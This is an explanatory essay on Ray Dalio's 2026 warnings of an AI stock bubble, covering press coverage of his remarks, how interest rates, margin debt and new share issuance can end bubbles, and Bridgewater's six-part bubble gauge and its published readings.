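# Ray Dalio's bubble indicators applied to AI stocks in August 2026

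## What Ray Dalio said about AI stocks in the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the American investor Ray Dalio said that AI stocks showed the classic signs of a bubble, a rise in share prices to a level that cannot last. AI stocks are shares whose price depends heavily on expected demand for AI, namely those of chip makers, large cloud companies, data-centre builders and AI model developers.

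Dalio founded Bridgewater Associates in 1975 and built it into the world's largest hedge fund, a private firm that invests for institutions and wealthy clients. He no longer runs it. His reputation for forecasting crashes rests largely on 2008, when Bridgewater gained 9.5% while the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, lost almost 40%.

His argument uses several market terms. A share is a slice of ownership in a company, and its market price is what the latest buyer paid. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its yield is the annual return it pays at its current price, so yields rise when bond prices fall. Leverage means buying assets with borrowed money, or with options and funds that have the same effect, and it magnifies both gains and losses.

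Dalio made the remarks on Steven Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. The programme's listing, The Diary Of CEO's *Ray Dalio* (2026), dates the episode to 30 July 2026 and gives its length as 90 minutes. Going by the chapter marks, about 14 minutes were on bubbles. Most of the rest was on gold, jobs, taxes, the decline of Britain and Dalio's theory of 80-year historical cycles. Fortune covered the remarks on 4 August in Lichtenberg's *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels* (2026). 董 published a fuller record, a transcript translated into Chinese, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn as *达利欧重大判断*.

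### The bubble passage

Bartlett began with a clip of an earlier guest, Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the Boston investment firm GMO, saying that the peak will probably come soon and that this is the biggest investment bubble in American history. "He's right," Dalio answered, adding that he would rather explain the reasoning than jump to the conclusion. He then described how bubbles work in general but didn't defend either of Grantham's claims, so it is unclear whether he was agreeing with the one about timing, the one about size, or both.

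In Dalio's account, a revolutionary technology appears, people decide it is a miracle, and they bet on it without asking whether the price makes sense, some of them with borrowed money. He thinks this can end badly even if the technology lives up to expectations. He told Bartlett that people are right to be excited about AI. In the 1920s, he said, American households were getting electric light, refrigerators, cars and radio for the first time, and people were right to expect great things of these inventions, but profits did not keep up with share prices. A company can triple its profits and still lose its shareholders a lot of money if they paid a price that made sense only with profits ten times as high.

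Dalio repeats in nearly every interview that "wealth is not the same as money." His example was a company that raises $50 million by selling a twentieth of its shares, which values the whole company at $1 billion. The founder who holds most of the rest becomes a billionaire, or close to one, on paper, though only $50 million has changed hands. "There's almost nothing that's easier to produce than stock," he said. The founder cannot spend the paper wealth without first selling shares to somebody who has cash, and if many owners try to sell in the same month, there may not be enough cash to buy their shares.

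In Dalio's account, the bubble ends when owners need money. His first examples in the transcript are a change in taxes and a rise in interest rates, which makes debts more expensive to service. Owners sell, prices fall, and the borrowing that helped raise prices now adds to the fall, because the shares securing the loans are worth less. People who have lost money spend less, restaurants lose customers, and a recession usually follows. The other trigger he named was a growing supply of new shares, as companies hurry to sell stock while investors will pay a lot for it. Lichtenberg reports interest rates and share issuance as the two forces that, in Dalio's word, "prick" a bubble. That is a fair summary, although it leaves out the need to pay taxes, which Dalio mentions alongside interest rates in the transcript and again in later interviews.

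Dalio also considered who holds the shares, and pointed to unsophisticated investors making leveraged bets, including purchases of leveraged exchange-traded funds. "It's more like they're crapshooting," he said. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of assets, and its own shares trade like a company's. A leveraged one is designed to multiply the daily movement of an index, typically by two or three. If the index drops 10% in a day, a triple-leveraged fund loses about 30%.

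When Bartlett asked whether he saw signs of a bubble, Dalio said "Yeah" three times and spoke of "classic signs". He qualified this by calling a bubble "a degree thing". If bubbles come in degrees, saying that the market is in one does not imply that prices have stopped rising or will stop soon.

Dalio distinguishes the evidence that a bubble exists from the events that end it, though news coverage tended to group high prices, interest rates and new shares together as three warning signs. In his account, a bubble consists of prices that buyers no longer check, so such prices are evidence of one. Higher rates and heavy share issuance end the bubble, but they can be absent for years while prices climb. They can also occur in a market with no bubble, where they might cause only an ordinary decline. Testing his warning therefore requires evidence on how far prices have departed from what the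 companies can earn and, separately, on whether owners are coming under pressure to sell or facing a large supply of new stock. Leverage mostly affects how fast and how far prices fall once the decline starts.

### What he left out, and what he told savers

Dalio has a numerical bubble gauge, built at Bridgewater, but he gave no reading from it on the podcast. He also did not give a date for a crash or tell listeners to sell.

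He advised people to diversify and not to try to time the market. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) had already reported his view that a bubble is not by itself a reason to sell. On the podcast he discussed shares, bonds, property, gold, bitcoin and cash, and he criticized cash most. He said people keep money in the bank because it feels safe, but over long periods it is the worst investment because inflation erodes its value. He gave the example of inflation of 3.5% to 4% a year and a bank that pays the same rate. The saver seems to break even but owes tax on the interest. With 4% interest, 4% inflation and a tax rate of, say, 25%, the saver keeps 3% after tax and loses about 1% of purchasing power every year.

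Dalio suggested holding 5% to 15% of an ordinary portfolio in hard money, meaning money that governments cannot print. He preferred gold to bitcoin for this, saying that gold tends to do well when shares and bonds do badly and that central banks hold it as a reserve. He said about 1% of his own holdings were in bitcoin.

Dalio expects owners of AI stocks to scramble for cash, yet he tells savers not to sit in cash. These views are consistent only if the timing of the scramble is unpredictable, so that a saver who waits in cash could lose to inflation for years beforehand. His refusal to name a date is therefore part of his position, and a reader who takes the podcast as a signal to get out of the market overlooks his advice against sitting in cash.

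### Two slips in the reporting

Lichtenberg credits Dalio with a thought experiment in which somebody buys a unit of an AI company for $100, borrows against it, and then sees its price fall to $25 with the loan still outstanding. In the transcript that 董 published, Bartlett gives the example, to check that he has understood, and he puts the loan at $50. Selling the unit after the crash would leave the borrower $25 short of repaying the loan. This assumes the borrower has spent the $50. A borrower who still had the money could repay the loan, but would still have lost three quarters of the original wealth. It matters little who gave the example, since Dalio had just explained the same mechanism in more general terms.

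The other slip is in Fortune's August headline, which has the AI bubble "nearing 1929, 2000 levels". On the podcast, Dalio used both years as examples of bubbles that burst and hurt the wider economy, but he did not say how close the present market was to either. That comparison comes from his interview with Bloomberg's Dani Burger on 3 June, at the Forbes Iconoclast Summit in New York. *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that the market was rising "close to—not at" the level of those years. A published summary of the interview, *AI Bubble Will Burst Eventually Says Bridgewater's Ray Dalio* (2026), also says the market was approaching those levels but had not reached them.

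In June, Dalio reported on his bubble indicators for US shares in general, which Lichtenberg describes as covering sentiment, concentration and valuation. In July, Dalio gave a judgement about AI enthusiasm without citing a measurement. Merging the two remarks wrongly suggests that he published a new reading in August. "Classic signs" also sounds much more final than "close to—not at".

### Grantham's case

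Grantham had been Bartlett's guest five weeks earlier, on 25 June. His argument is more mechanical than Dalio's. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend. A standard deviation measures the usual spread around an average, and if prices followed a bell curve, about one reading in 44 would be that high. GMO studied more than 300 such episodes across all kinds of assets. Grantham writes that in the stock markets of large developed countries, prices had returned to the old trend after every bubble until the one that peaked in the US in December 2021. The S&P 500 fell 25% in 2022, but he says the arrival of ChatGPT cut the decline short and started an AI bubble before the older one had fully deflated.

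The dates fit this story only loosely. The market fell from January to October 2022, and Grantham dates ChatGPT's release to December, so the fall had ended before the chatbot was public. AI can't explain why prices stopped falling, though it can explain why they then rose so far.

Lichtenberg lists Grantham's earlier successful calls on Japan before its crash in the early 1990s, dot-com shares, and US housing in September 2007. Grantham's timing has been less reliable. In January 2026 he wrote that the key signs of a major top, such as a collapse of the most speculative stocks, were "not yet evident". By June he was telling Bartlett that everything fitted. The Diary Of CEO promoted that episode, *Stock Market EMERGENCY* (2026), with the claim that the collapse was "weeks away", but the S&P 500 was at a record high fifteen weeks later.

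Dalio said "He's right" about Grantham, but the two measure different things. Grantham's definition of a bubble has a threshold, and Dalio's does not. Both think that AI stocks cost too much and that the technology is real, but the exchange probably doesn't show any further agreement.

### Before and after the podcast

Dalio's view of AI stocks had been hardening for months. In November 2025, he thought there was clearly a bubble but saw no "pricking" yet, and he warned that "a lot can go up before the bubble bursts" (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, he still thought the bubble was at an early stage, according to *Ray Dalio says AI is in ‘the early stages of a bubble’* (Bove, 2026).

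In the June interview, Dalio also gave a reason why companies, and not only investors, invest too much. "Nobody can get it exactly right," he said in Bloomberg's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026). A company either spends enormous sums to capture its share of the market, without worrying whether it is spending too much, or holds back and loses that share. The industry as a whole can therefore build too much even when each company's choice is sensible.

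He returned to this in September, in a video for the World Economic Forum. He said that everybody wants to invest in a great new technology, so they over-invest and create debt, and the boom ends in a bust. Pringle (2026), in *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*, quotes his forecast that AI will be one of the biggest forces for productivity and also a bubble with "devastating effects on many people". Pringle contrasts this with a note from Conrad DeQuadros, head of economics at Citi Wealth, who observed that earlier investment bubbles squeezed corporate profit margins, whereas US margins in August 2026 were close to their highest ever. The objection matters because profits falling behind prices is central to Dalio's account of the 1920s. It does not rule out a bubble, since prices can outrun even very high profits, but a bubble with margins this high would be unusual.

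On 7 October, at a Forbes conference in Singapore, Dalio came closest to predicting when the bubble would burst. According to IANS's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026), he said that higher interest rates, the debt behind AI investment and possible wealth taxes could end the bubble. He said the market was in the part of the cycle before the bursting and "I think we are close to that," but he again gave no date.

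## How higher interest rates and new shares can end a bubble

Economists usually explain the effect of interest rates on share prices with a short formula for what a share is worth to somebody who keeps it forever. The owner receives a dividend, a cash payment out of profits, every year. A payment that arrives later is worth less today, because the buyer could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. If the dividend grows at a constant rate, today's values of all the future payments add up to:

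price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is the return that buyers demand for holding the share. It is the yield on US government debt (the Treasury yield) plus the equity risk premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over government bonds.

A share with a dividend of $2, a required return of 7% and dividend growth of 5% has a price of 2 ÷ (0.07 − 0.05), or $100. If Treasury yields rise by one percentage point and nothing else changes, the required return rises to 8% and the price falls by a third, to 2 ÷ 0.03, or about $67.

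Shares whose profits lie far in the future fall most when interest rates rise. A share in a mature company that pays a $5 dividend, growing by 2% a year, also costs $100 at a required return of 7%, but at 8% it still costs about $83. Buyers of AI stocks are mostly paying for profits they expect years from now, so these stocks should be unusually sensitive to rates.

But the formula assumes that the higher return lasts forever. If buyers demand 8% for one year and then go back to 7%, the price falls only from $100 to about $99. A brief rise in the policy rate, the short-term interest rate set by the US Federal Reserve, should therefore hardly change what a share is worth. If a brief rise ends a bubble, it must do so through something other than valuation, which in Dalio's account is mainly debt.

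### Loans and forced sales

In a November 2025 essay quoted in Business Today's *‘Watch out for a burst’* (2025), Dalio wrote that bubbles burst "because the money flowing into the asset begins to dry up", not because people decide that profits will disappoint. This is too strong as a general rule. If buyers of the $100 share lower their growth forecast from 5% to 4%, the price falls to $67 without anybody needing cash. But debt can force an owner to sell even when their opinion of the company hasn't changed.

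Suppose a buyer borrows half the price of the $100 share at 4% interest. The dividend just covers the interest of $2 a year. At 6% the interest is $3, so the buyer must find another dollar each year or sell. In the essay, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst"* (2025), Dalio explains the crash of 1929 this way. People had bought shares on credit and had to sell when their debt payments exceeded what the shares brought in.

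A falling price can also force investors who borrowed to buy shares to sell them. According to *Know What Triggers a Margin Call*, a guide from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, a broker can generally lend up to 50% of a share's purchase price. After that, the owner's equity, meaning the value of the shares minus the loan, must not fall below 25% of their value. A buyer who owes $50 on a share now worth $67 has equity of $17, or about 25%. The one-point rise in the required return is therefore enough to expose somebody who borrowed the maximum to a margin call, the broker's demand for more cash. Some brokers require 30% or 40% equity, so their customers would reach the limit at about $71 or $83. Brokers can raise these requirements without written notice, for example when a share's price is swinging widely.

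The forced sale is larger than the shortfall. Suppose the price drops to $60 and an investor holds 100 shares against a loan of $5,000. The equity is $1,000 and the required equity is $1,500, leaving a $500 shortfall. Each dollar of sales lowers the required equity by only 25 cents, so the investor has to sell $2,000 worth of shares, a third of the holding. Brokers don't have to issue a margin call before selling, and they may choose which assets to sell, so a fall in AI stocks can lead to sales of unrelated shares in the same accounts.

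If the price falls to $25, as in the podcast's example, a buyer who owes $50 still has $25 of debt after selling the share. A broker would normally have sold near $67 and recovered the whole loan, so the example fits a fall too sudden for the broker to react, or a loan outside these rules, such as one secured on shares in a private company. If the borrower can't pay, the lender loses the remaining $25 and has less to lend. According to Dalio's essay, defaults and weaker collateral reduce credit, which forces more owners to sell and drives the decline further.

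Falling share prices hurt the wider economy partly by reducing shareholders' spending. Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns the latest market boom*, reports that the richest tenth of Americans own nearly 90% of shares and do roughly half of all consumer spending. Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, use an estimate that households spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar their shares gain. If losses work the same way, a $10 trillion fall in share prices would cut spending by about $300 billion, roughly 1% of a year's US output. Businesses that lost those sales would cut staff or wages, and their employees would then spend less too. This would hurt the economy but probably not cause a depression, which would also take widespread defaults and a collapse in lending.

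### How little cash stands behind paper wealth

In Dalio's example of the company that raises $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, the existing owners hold $950 million of paper wealth, which is the market value of the shares they have not sold. If another investor then pays $2 million for a thousandth of the company, the valuation doubles to $2 billion, so $2 million in cash has added $1 billion of paper wealth. Stock exchanges work the same way, because the price of the latest trade sets the value of every share. A small sale at a lower price makes every owner poorer on paper.

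Dalio applies this to the whole country. According to Business Today, he puts the wealth of US households at around $150 trillion and their cash at less than $5 trillion. He argues that a wealth tax of 1% to 2% would cost households $1 trillion to $2 trillion a year, and that they would have to sell assets to raise nearly all of it. (On the full $150 trillion, the tax would be $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion.) He also compares the value of US shares with the money supply. The ratio is above 400%, higher than in 1929 or 2000.

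These ratios are less alarming than they look. When someone buys a share, the cash passes to the seller, who can buy something else with it. Tax payments return to private bank accounts when the government spends them. The same $5 trillion can therefore pay for far more than $5 trillion of sales in a year. Neither ratio measures how low prices must go before people with cash will buy, which matters more.

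### Why extra shares may lower prices

*Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) models how a bubble depends on the float, the number of shares investors can trade. In the model, investors disagree about what a share is worth, and each will take on more shares only at a lower price, because a larger holding is riskier. Pessimists can't sell short (borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less). They can only stay out of the market, so when the float is small, the optimists set the price.

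Suppose that optimists value a share at $120 and pessimists at $80, and that each group wants the price to be $1 lower for every extra share it holds. With 10 tradable shares, the optimists buy them all at $110. If pessimists could sell short, the price would be $95, so the bubble is worth $15. The same calculation for larger floats gives:

| Tradable shares | Price | Price with short selling | Bubble |
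|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $110 | $95 | $15 |
| 20 | $100 | $90 | $10 |
| 30 | $90 | $85 | $5 |
| 40 | $80 | $80 | $0 |

At 40 shares the bubble is gone, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company, because the optimists can't buy the additional shares at a high price.

Buyers in the model may also pay more than they themselves think a share is worth, because opinions shift and they hope to resell to somebody more optimistic. When both groups start with the same opinion, this hope adds the following amount to the price:

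B = E[max(l − Q/(ητ), 0)]

E is the expected value, l is the future gap between the two groups' valuations, Q is the float, η is each group's capacity to bear risk, and τ is the precision they attribute to their estimates. Resale is profitable only if l exceeds Q/(ητ). A larger float raises that threshold, so the chance to resell at a profit is worth less.

Hong and colleagues then tried numbers meant to resemble the internet stocks of 2000. They assumed that 80% of the starting price was bubble, half of it from optimism and half from hopes of resale. Doubling the float lowered the price by about 15%, tripling it by 51% and quadrupling it by 76%. When the bubble came from optimism alone, quadrupling the float lowered the price by only 22%. The 76% fall removes nearly all of the assumed bubble, but it is not an estimate of how much of any real price was bubble.

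Internet stocks may instead have collapsed as their float grew because short selling became easier, or because investors learned that the companies were worth less than they had thought. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but argue that neither easily explains why trading volume and price swings also shrank after the crash, as they do in the model.

The model also applies to lock-ups, the periods after an IPO in which insiders may not sell their shares. About 60% of newly listed shares do worse than expected on the day the lock-up ends, even though everybody knows the date in advance and the price should already reflect it. In the model, each group of investors believes the insiders share its opinion. The optimists therefore expect insiders to keep most of their shares, and the price falls when insiders sell more than the optimists expected.

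The art market offers an unusual test because an artist's death ends the supply of new work. Pénasse, Renneboog and Scheinkman (2020), in *When a Master Dies*, found that a premature death permanently raised prices by 54.7% and the volume of resales by 63.2%. Scarcity alone could explain the higher prices, so the extra resales are better evidence for speculation, though publicity about the death may also have increased trading.

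The theory fits newly listed AI companies better than Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, because nearly all of Nvidia's shares already trade and pessimists can easily sell them short. The end of a lock-up may matter more for the new companies than the IPO.

### How strongly money flows move the market

New shares in a few companies could also lower prices across the whole market if investors have to sell other holdings to buy them. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that the total value of the US stock market rises by about $5 when investors move $1 from bonds into shares, and falls by about the same amount when they move $1 back. Estimates range from $3 to $8.

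The way many funds operate can explain an effect this large. Imagine that a single fund owns the whole market and that its rules require it to keep 80% of its assets in shares. It starts with $80 in shares and $20 in bonds. Savers add $1.25, of which $1 is meant for shares. The fund already owns every share, so its bids only push up the price. It stops bidding when the shares are worth $85, because its $21.25 in bonds and cash is then a fifth of the total again.

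Now suppose instead that companies sell this fund $1 of new shares. Its bond holdings fall to $19, which must again be a fifth of the total, so its shares can be worth only $76. Of that, $1 is new shares, so the old shares have fallen from $80 to $75. The fall is smaller if the companies' spending brings some or all of that dollar back to the fund as new savings.

Real investors are more flexible than this fund, and economists disagree about the size of the effect. Gabaix and Koijen measured how prices responded to changes in large investors' holdings that common economic causes did not explain. Using a related method, *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) finds a demand response only a quarter as strong as theirs, which would imply that $1 moves the market by $20. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, starts from how individual orders move prices and derives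 an effect on the order of $1 for each dollar. In Bouchaud's theory, the effect is larger for volatile shares and smaller for heavily traded ones, and the big AI stocks are both volatile and heavily traded. Because these estimates differ so widely, the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. In Gabaix and Koijen's model, a permanent flow moves prices permanently. But *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) cites research by Coval and Stafford, who found that when investor withdrawals forced mutual funds to sell, the prices of shares those funds held in common fell and later recovered. Owners without debt can wait for such a recovery, but it comes too late for borrowers whose brokers have already sold their shares.

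### Objections and replies

Interest rates often rise because the economy is growing faster, and then share prices need not fall. In the formula, the price is $100 whether the required return is 7% and growth is 5%, or the required return is 8% and growth is 6%. With a required return of 8% and growth of 6.5%, the price rises to $133. Inflation can have a similar effect, since it tends to raise dividends in money terms along with interest rates. The price falls if the required return rises by more than expected growth.

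Dalio's argument still partly holds. A borrower whose interest bill rises from $2 to $3 owes the extra dollar whatever the reason for the rise, and faster growth elsewhere in the economy may not increase the dividend on that share. In a bubble, buyers may also have already counted on very fast growth, so that good economic news adds little to the price while the higher rate still lowers it.

Standard finance theory also gives little reason to fear new shares. In an efficient market, where prices reflect all available information, a share is worth its future dividends no matter how many others are for sale. If a company worth $950 million sells $50 million of new shares, it gains $50 million in cash and is worth $1 billion, so the old shares are still worth $950 million. If selling pushed the price below what the shares are worth, bargain hunters would buy them.

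Gabaix and Koijen doubt that enough such investors exist. Hedge funds own less than 5% of the market and often have to sell in bad times, when their clients withdraw money. Many other funds must hold a fixed share of their assets in stocks. Trading volume is high, but most trades exchange one share for another and bring no new money into the market. They stress, however, that this remains a hypothesis. They also give a smaller and more tentative estimate for companies' own transactions: $1 spent on buying back shares instead of paying dividends adds about $2 to the market's value. Issuing shares might have the opposite effect, but the comparison is loose because AI companies sell shares mainly to pay for growth, not dividends.

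There is more evidence on individual companies. Several studies find that buying 1% of a company's shares raises its price by about 2%, according to Aditya Chaudhry of Ohio State University. He was discussing a 2026 paper by van Binsbergen, David and Opp that challenges the methods behind such estimates. Wang (2025), in *Estimating Investor Demand Elasticity with Endogenous Firm Responses*, identifies a source of error directly relevant to Dalio's warning. Companies sell shares when demand is high and can use the cash to improve the business. Wang attributes about 29% of the initial price response to these improvements. Correcting for this lowers Wang's estimate of the price increase from a 1% purchase from 0.8% to roughly 0.6%.

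On the podcast, Lichtenberg reports, Dalio gave the example of a friend who runs an AI company. The friend was raising hundreds of millions of dollars because he expected a downturn and planned to buy struggling competitors during it. The new shares add to the supply that investors must buy, but the money raised could leave this company stronger after a crash.

Eugene Fama, the University of Chicago economist most closely associated with the theory of efficient markets, raises a more basic objection, that nobody can reliably identify a bubble in advance. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable steep fall, and a fall that people explain afterwards was not necessarily predictable beforehand. Any claim that a price is too high also depends on a theory of the right price, which may be wrong. Under the formula, the $100 share is fairly priced if dividends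 grow by 5% a year forever but 50% too expensive if they grow by 4%, and nobody can forecast permanent growth to within one percentage point.

Comparing prices with current profits doesn't settle the matter either, because those profits may not last. Lichtenberg quotes Peter Oppenheimer of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, who sees no valuation bubble in technology but thinks there "may be an earnings bubble", in which shares look reasonably priced relative to profits that are too high to last. Peter Berezin of BCA Research has argued much the same. If the dividend in the example fell from $2 to $1.20 and nothing else changed, the price would drop from $100 to $60, and the ratio of price to dividend wouldn't have predicted the drop.

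People who think bubbles can be recognized can answer that some of the conditions for a crash are visible beforehand. Investors can look up when a lock-up ends and whether a share is hard to sell short, and they can track the total of loans secured on shares. It would take statistical evidence to show whether such signals have predicted crashes. Dalio concedes part of Fama's point by refusing to give a date, but he can still claim that owners with large debts will have to sell sooner than owners without them, whatever the right price is.

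## Dalio's six-part bubble gauge and its published readings

To recognize a bubble, Dalio uses a gauge that Bridgewater computes from six measures of the market. He explained it in February 2021 in Bridgewater's *Stock Market Bubble?*, where he defined a bubble as "an unsustainably high price". The gauge compares US shares with their own history since 1910 and reports a percentile, the share of past readings below the current one. It reached the 100th percentile in the bubbles of 1929 and 2000 and stood at about the 77th in February 2021.

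The February 2021 reading was at the 77th percentile, which is high but not rare. The market looked more like a bubble in 23% of the 111 years covered, or about 25 years.

### The six measures

**Price.** Bridgewater compares share prices with traditional measures of value. *What Ray Dalio's 'bubble indicator' says about the Magnificent Seven* (Farran, 2024) gives earnings per share and book value per share (the net worth on a company's balance sheet, divided by its number of shares) as examples. In February 2021, the price measure stood at about the 82nd percentile, somewhat below its 1929 and 2000 levels.

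**Assumed growth.** For each company, Bridgewater calculates how fast earnings would have to grow for the shares to return more than bonds, then adds up the results. It keeps the exact formula secret, but the dividend arithmetic from the previous section illustrates the idea. A $100 share that pays $2 a year yields 2%. If bonds yield 4%, the dividend must grow by more than 2% a year for the share to beat them. If bond yields rise to 5%, it must grow by more than 3%. A higher share price also raises the required growth, because it lowers the dividend yield. The measure stood at the 77th percentile in February 2021, compared with the 100th in both 1929 and 2000. Shares were expensive in 2021, but bonds yielded so little that beating them did not take extraordinary growth.

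Interest rates enter the gauge mainly through this competition with shares. On the podcast, Dalio instead stressed that higher rates make debts costlier and force owners to sell. Of the six measures, leverage is the most relevant to forced selling, because buyers who have borrowed are more likely to have to sell in a downturn.

**New buyers.** Rising prices tend to attract first-time share buyers, most of whom Dalio considers unsophisticated. In February 2021 this measure was at the 95th percentile, the highest of the six, after large numbers of small investors bought the most popular shares.

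**Optimism.** Dalio reasons that the more bullish investors are, the more of their money they have already invested, so they are less likely to keep buying and more likely to sell. The reading was about the 85th percentile. This part of the gauge includes IPOs as a sign of mood, and the IPO market was the hottest since 2000, partly because of SPACs, shell companies that raise money on a stock exchange and then look for a business to buy. The reading would have been higher if professional fund managers had not become less enthusiastic and if share buybacks and takeovers had been more than moderate.

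Heavy buybacks thus seem to count as exuberance, just as a rush of IPOs does, although buybacks reduce the number of shares on the market and IPOs increase it. So the gauge can't show whether the supply of shares is growing, which is what matters in Dalio's account of how bubbles end.

**Leverage.** Bridgewater looks at borrowing by all the main groups of investors and treats options as a form of it. A call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, costs a fraction of what the share does, so investors can make a large bet with little money. The reading was just under the 80th percentile. Trading in call options on single shares was at a record, mostly because of small investors, and Bridgewater saw no excessive leverage among other investors.

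**Forward purchases.** In commodity and property markets, buyers who expect higher prices stockpile goods or sign contracts early. The stock market has no close equivalent, so Bridgewater mainly uses companies' spending on buildings and equipment, on the theory that companies that invest heavily expect demand to keep growing. It also counts takeovers. This measure had the weakest reading of the six in February 2021 because the pandemic had cut demand, which reduced investment.

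### From single shares to one reading

Bridgewater collects several statistics for each measure and applies them to individual shares. It combines the six results into an index for each share and then combines those indexes into a market reading.

Bridgewater also uses the share-level indexes to count how many companies are in a bubble. In February 2021, about 5% of the 1,000 largest US companies, mainly young technology companies, were in one. At the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000, when the overall gauge was at the 100th percentile, the proportion was still only around a tenth. The market can therefore be unsafe even when most shares look reasonably priced.

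Dalio has published readings for the separate measures at least twice since. Nordot carried his May 2022 update. His 2024 post appeared on GuruFocus, and Farran summarized the individual readings.

| Measure | February 2021 | May 2022 | Early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 82nd | 50th | 73rd |
| Assumed growth | 77th | 60th | 67th |
| New buyers | 95th | near pre-pandemic average | 55th |
| Optimism | 85th | significantly negative | neutral to slightly positive |
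| Leverage | just under 80th | 50th | 23rd |
| Forward purchases | weakest of the six | 40th | 38th |
| Overall | 77th | 40th | 52nd |

Bridgewater keeps the weights secret, but a simple average comes fairly close to these numbers. For 2021, it implies that forward purchases were at about the 44th percentile, which would indeed make them the weakest measure. For 2024, it implies that optimism was at about the 56th, which matches "neutral to slightly positive" well. The fit is worse for May 2022, when new buyers and optimism would have had to average about the 20th percentile. That fits the gloomy mood but looks low for new buyers. The real formula may well be more complicated.

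The AI boom is largely one of investment spending, and weak investment spending held the gauge down in 2021. If the gauge's six indicators have roughly equal weights, the AI boom should therefore push it up in a way that the 2021 boom did not. For example, raising forward purchases from the 44th percentile to the 95th would have lifted the overall reading for February 2021 from 77 to about 85.

### The 2024 reading of the large technology companies

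By early 2024 the market had been rising for more than a year, and the "Magnificent 7" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) accounted for much of the gain. Their combined value had grown by over 80% since January 2023, and they made up more than a quarter of the S&P 500. Dalio judged them "a bit frothy" but not in a full bubble. He thought Alphabet and Meta looked somewhat cheap and Tesla somewhat expensive, and he did not see excessive borrowing or a rush of naive buyers.

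Farran reports that trading in the seven shares was near a record in dollars but ordinary as a proportion of their market value. The companies' investment spending was at a record relative to both their sales and the US economy. The assumed-growth measure for the whole market had also risen over the previous two years, which Farran attributes to higher bond yields.

Dalio was less confident than usual about this verdict. His view of what the companies were worth depended partly on analysts' profit forecasts, and he had no firm opinion on how much generative AI would change those profits. Relying on forecasts is a weakness of the gauge, because if AI stocks are in what Oppenheimer calls an earnings bubble, the forecasts are too high and the shares will look cheaper than they are. The assumed-growth measure is a partial safeguard, because it uses the price to work out how much growth buyers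 must be counting on.

### "About 80%" and the later remarks

Since autumn 2025, Dalio has mostly described his indicator in interviews, using words or round numbers. In late October he told CNBC that it was relatively high, according to investingLive's *Dalio warns of swelling market bubble and ‘ticking time bomb’ U.S. deficit*. On 20 November he gave CNBC a figure, which Bove reports as "about 80%" of the euphoria before the crashes of 1929 and 2000. Stocktwits' *Ray Dalio Reportedly Says We’re 80% Into A Full-Blown ‘AI Bubble’* reports it as 80% of the way into a similar bubble.

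In December he again compared the market to both years, this time separately. Marlow (2025), in *Billionaire Ray Dalio Issues Alert To Investors, Says ‘Cracks Emerging’*, quotes him as saying that the bubble was "quite similar to 2000" but not at the level of 1929. In January 2026 he wrote that the AI boom was in the early stages of a bubble, and in June he put US shares "close to—not at" the level of both years. In October the headline of Rijo (2026), *Ray Dalio says his bubble indicator puts AI level with 1929*, went further by placing AI level with both years. That would be a higher reading than June's, but the headline is weak evidence for it, because Fortune's August headline also put Dalio's view more neatly than he had.

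The published readings of 77, 40, 52, 80 and one in the nineties probably do not share a scale, so comparing them directly could be misleading.

A percentile ranks a reading against other readings, so the 80th percentile is not the same as 80% of an earlier level. Suppose the gauge had an underlying score that peaked at 100 in 1929 and exceeded 80 in only five of the past hundred years. A score of 80 would be 80% of the peak but at the 95th percentile, while the 77th percentile, the February 2021 reading, might correspond to a score of only 50. If Dalio meant 80% of the peak, the market of November 2025 would then have been far more extreme than that of February 2021. If he meant the 80th percentile, the two were almost the same, and the market had been more bubble-like for about 25 of the previous 125 years.

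Judging by Dalio's earlier usage, "about 80%" is probably roughly the 80th percentile, though his words in November, taken literally, mean a proportion. In his May 2022 update, he wrote that the market had been "70% of the way toward the highest bubble" in January, put the current reading of the same gauge at the 40th percentile, and said it had reached "100%" in the late 1920s and late 1990s. He seems to use percentages and percentiles interchangeably.

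Differences between extreme markets also don't show up in percentiles near the top of the scale. A market twice as extreme as 1929's would still read 100. The gauge gave the same reading for 1929 and 2000, so when Dalio ranked the present bubble differently against each of them in December, he must have used something else, perhaps the underlying scores or his own judgement.

The measures cited have also changed. In October 2025 Dalio mentioned ownership patterns and financing alongside valuation. In November, according to Stocktwits, he named leverage, money supply and the concentration of wealth. In June 2026 Lichtenberg listed sentiment, concentration and valuation. Neither money supply nor concentration is among the six measures. Dalio may have revised the gauge, or he may be combining it with other indicators when he speaks. The January remark doesn't fit either scale easily, since a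 market at 80% of its worst historical extremes is hardly in the early stages of a bubble. Perhaps he meant only AI stocks, or that the end was still far off.

Bridgewater was less alarmed about AI stocks than its founder. In late 2025, its co-chief investment officer Greg Jensen wrote in *The AI Boom Has Reached a More Dangerous Phase* that the bubble was "likely ahead of us". A year earlier he had considered most AI companies cheap relative to their likely future, but he now found the picture "more nuanced". He also expected interest rates to affect AI investment less than usual, because the people paying for it believe the stakes are enormous and will stop only if they lose that belief. If he is right, higher rates could still lower AI share prices but would do less to slow the spending.

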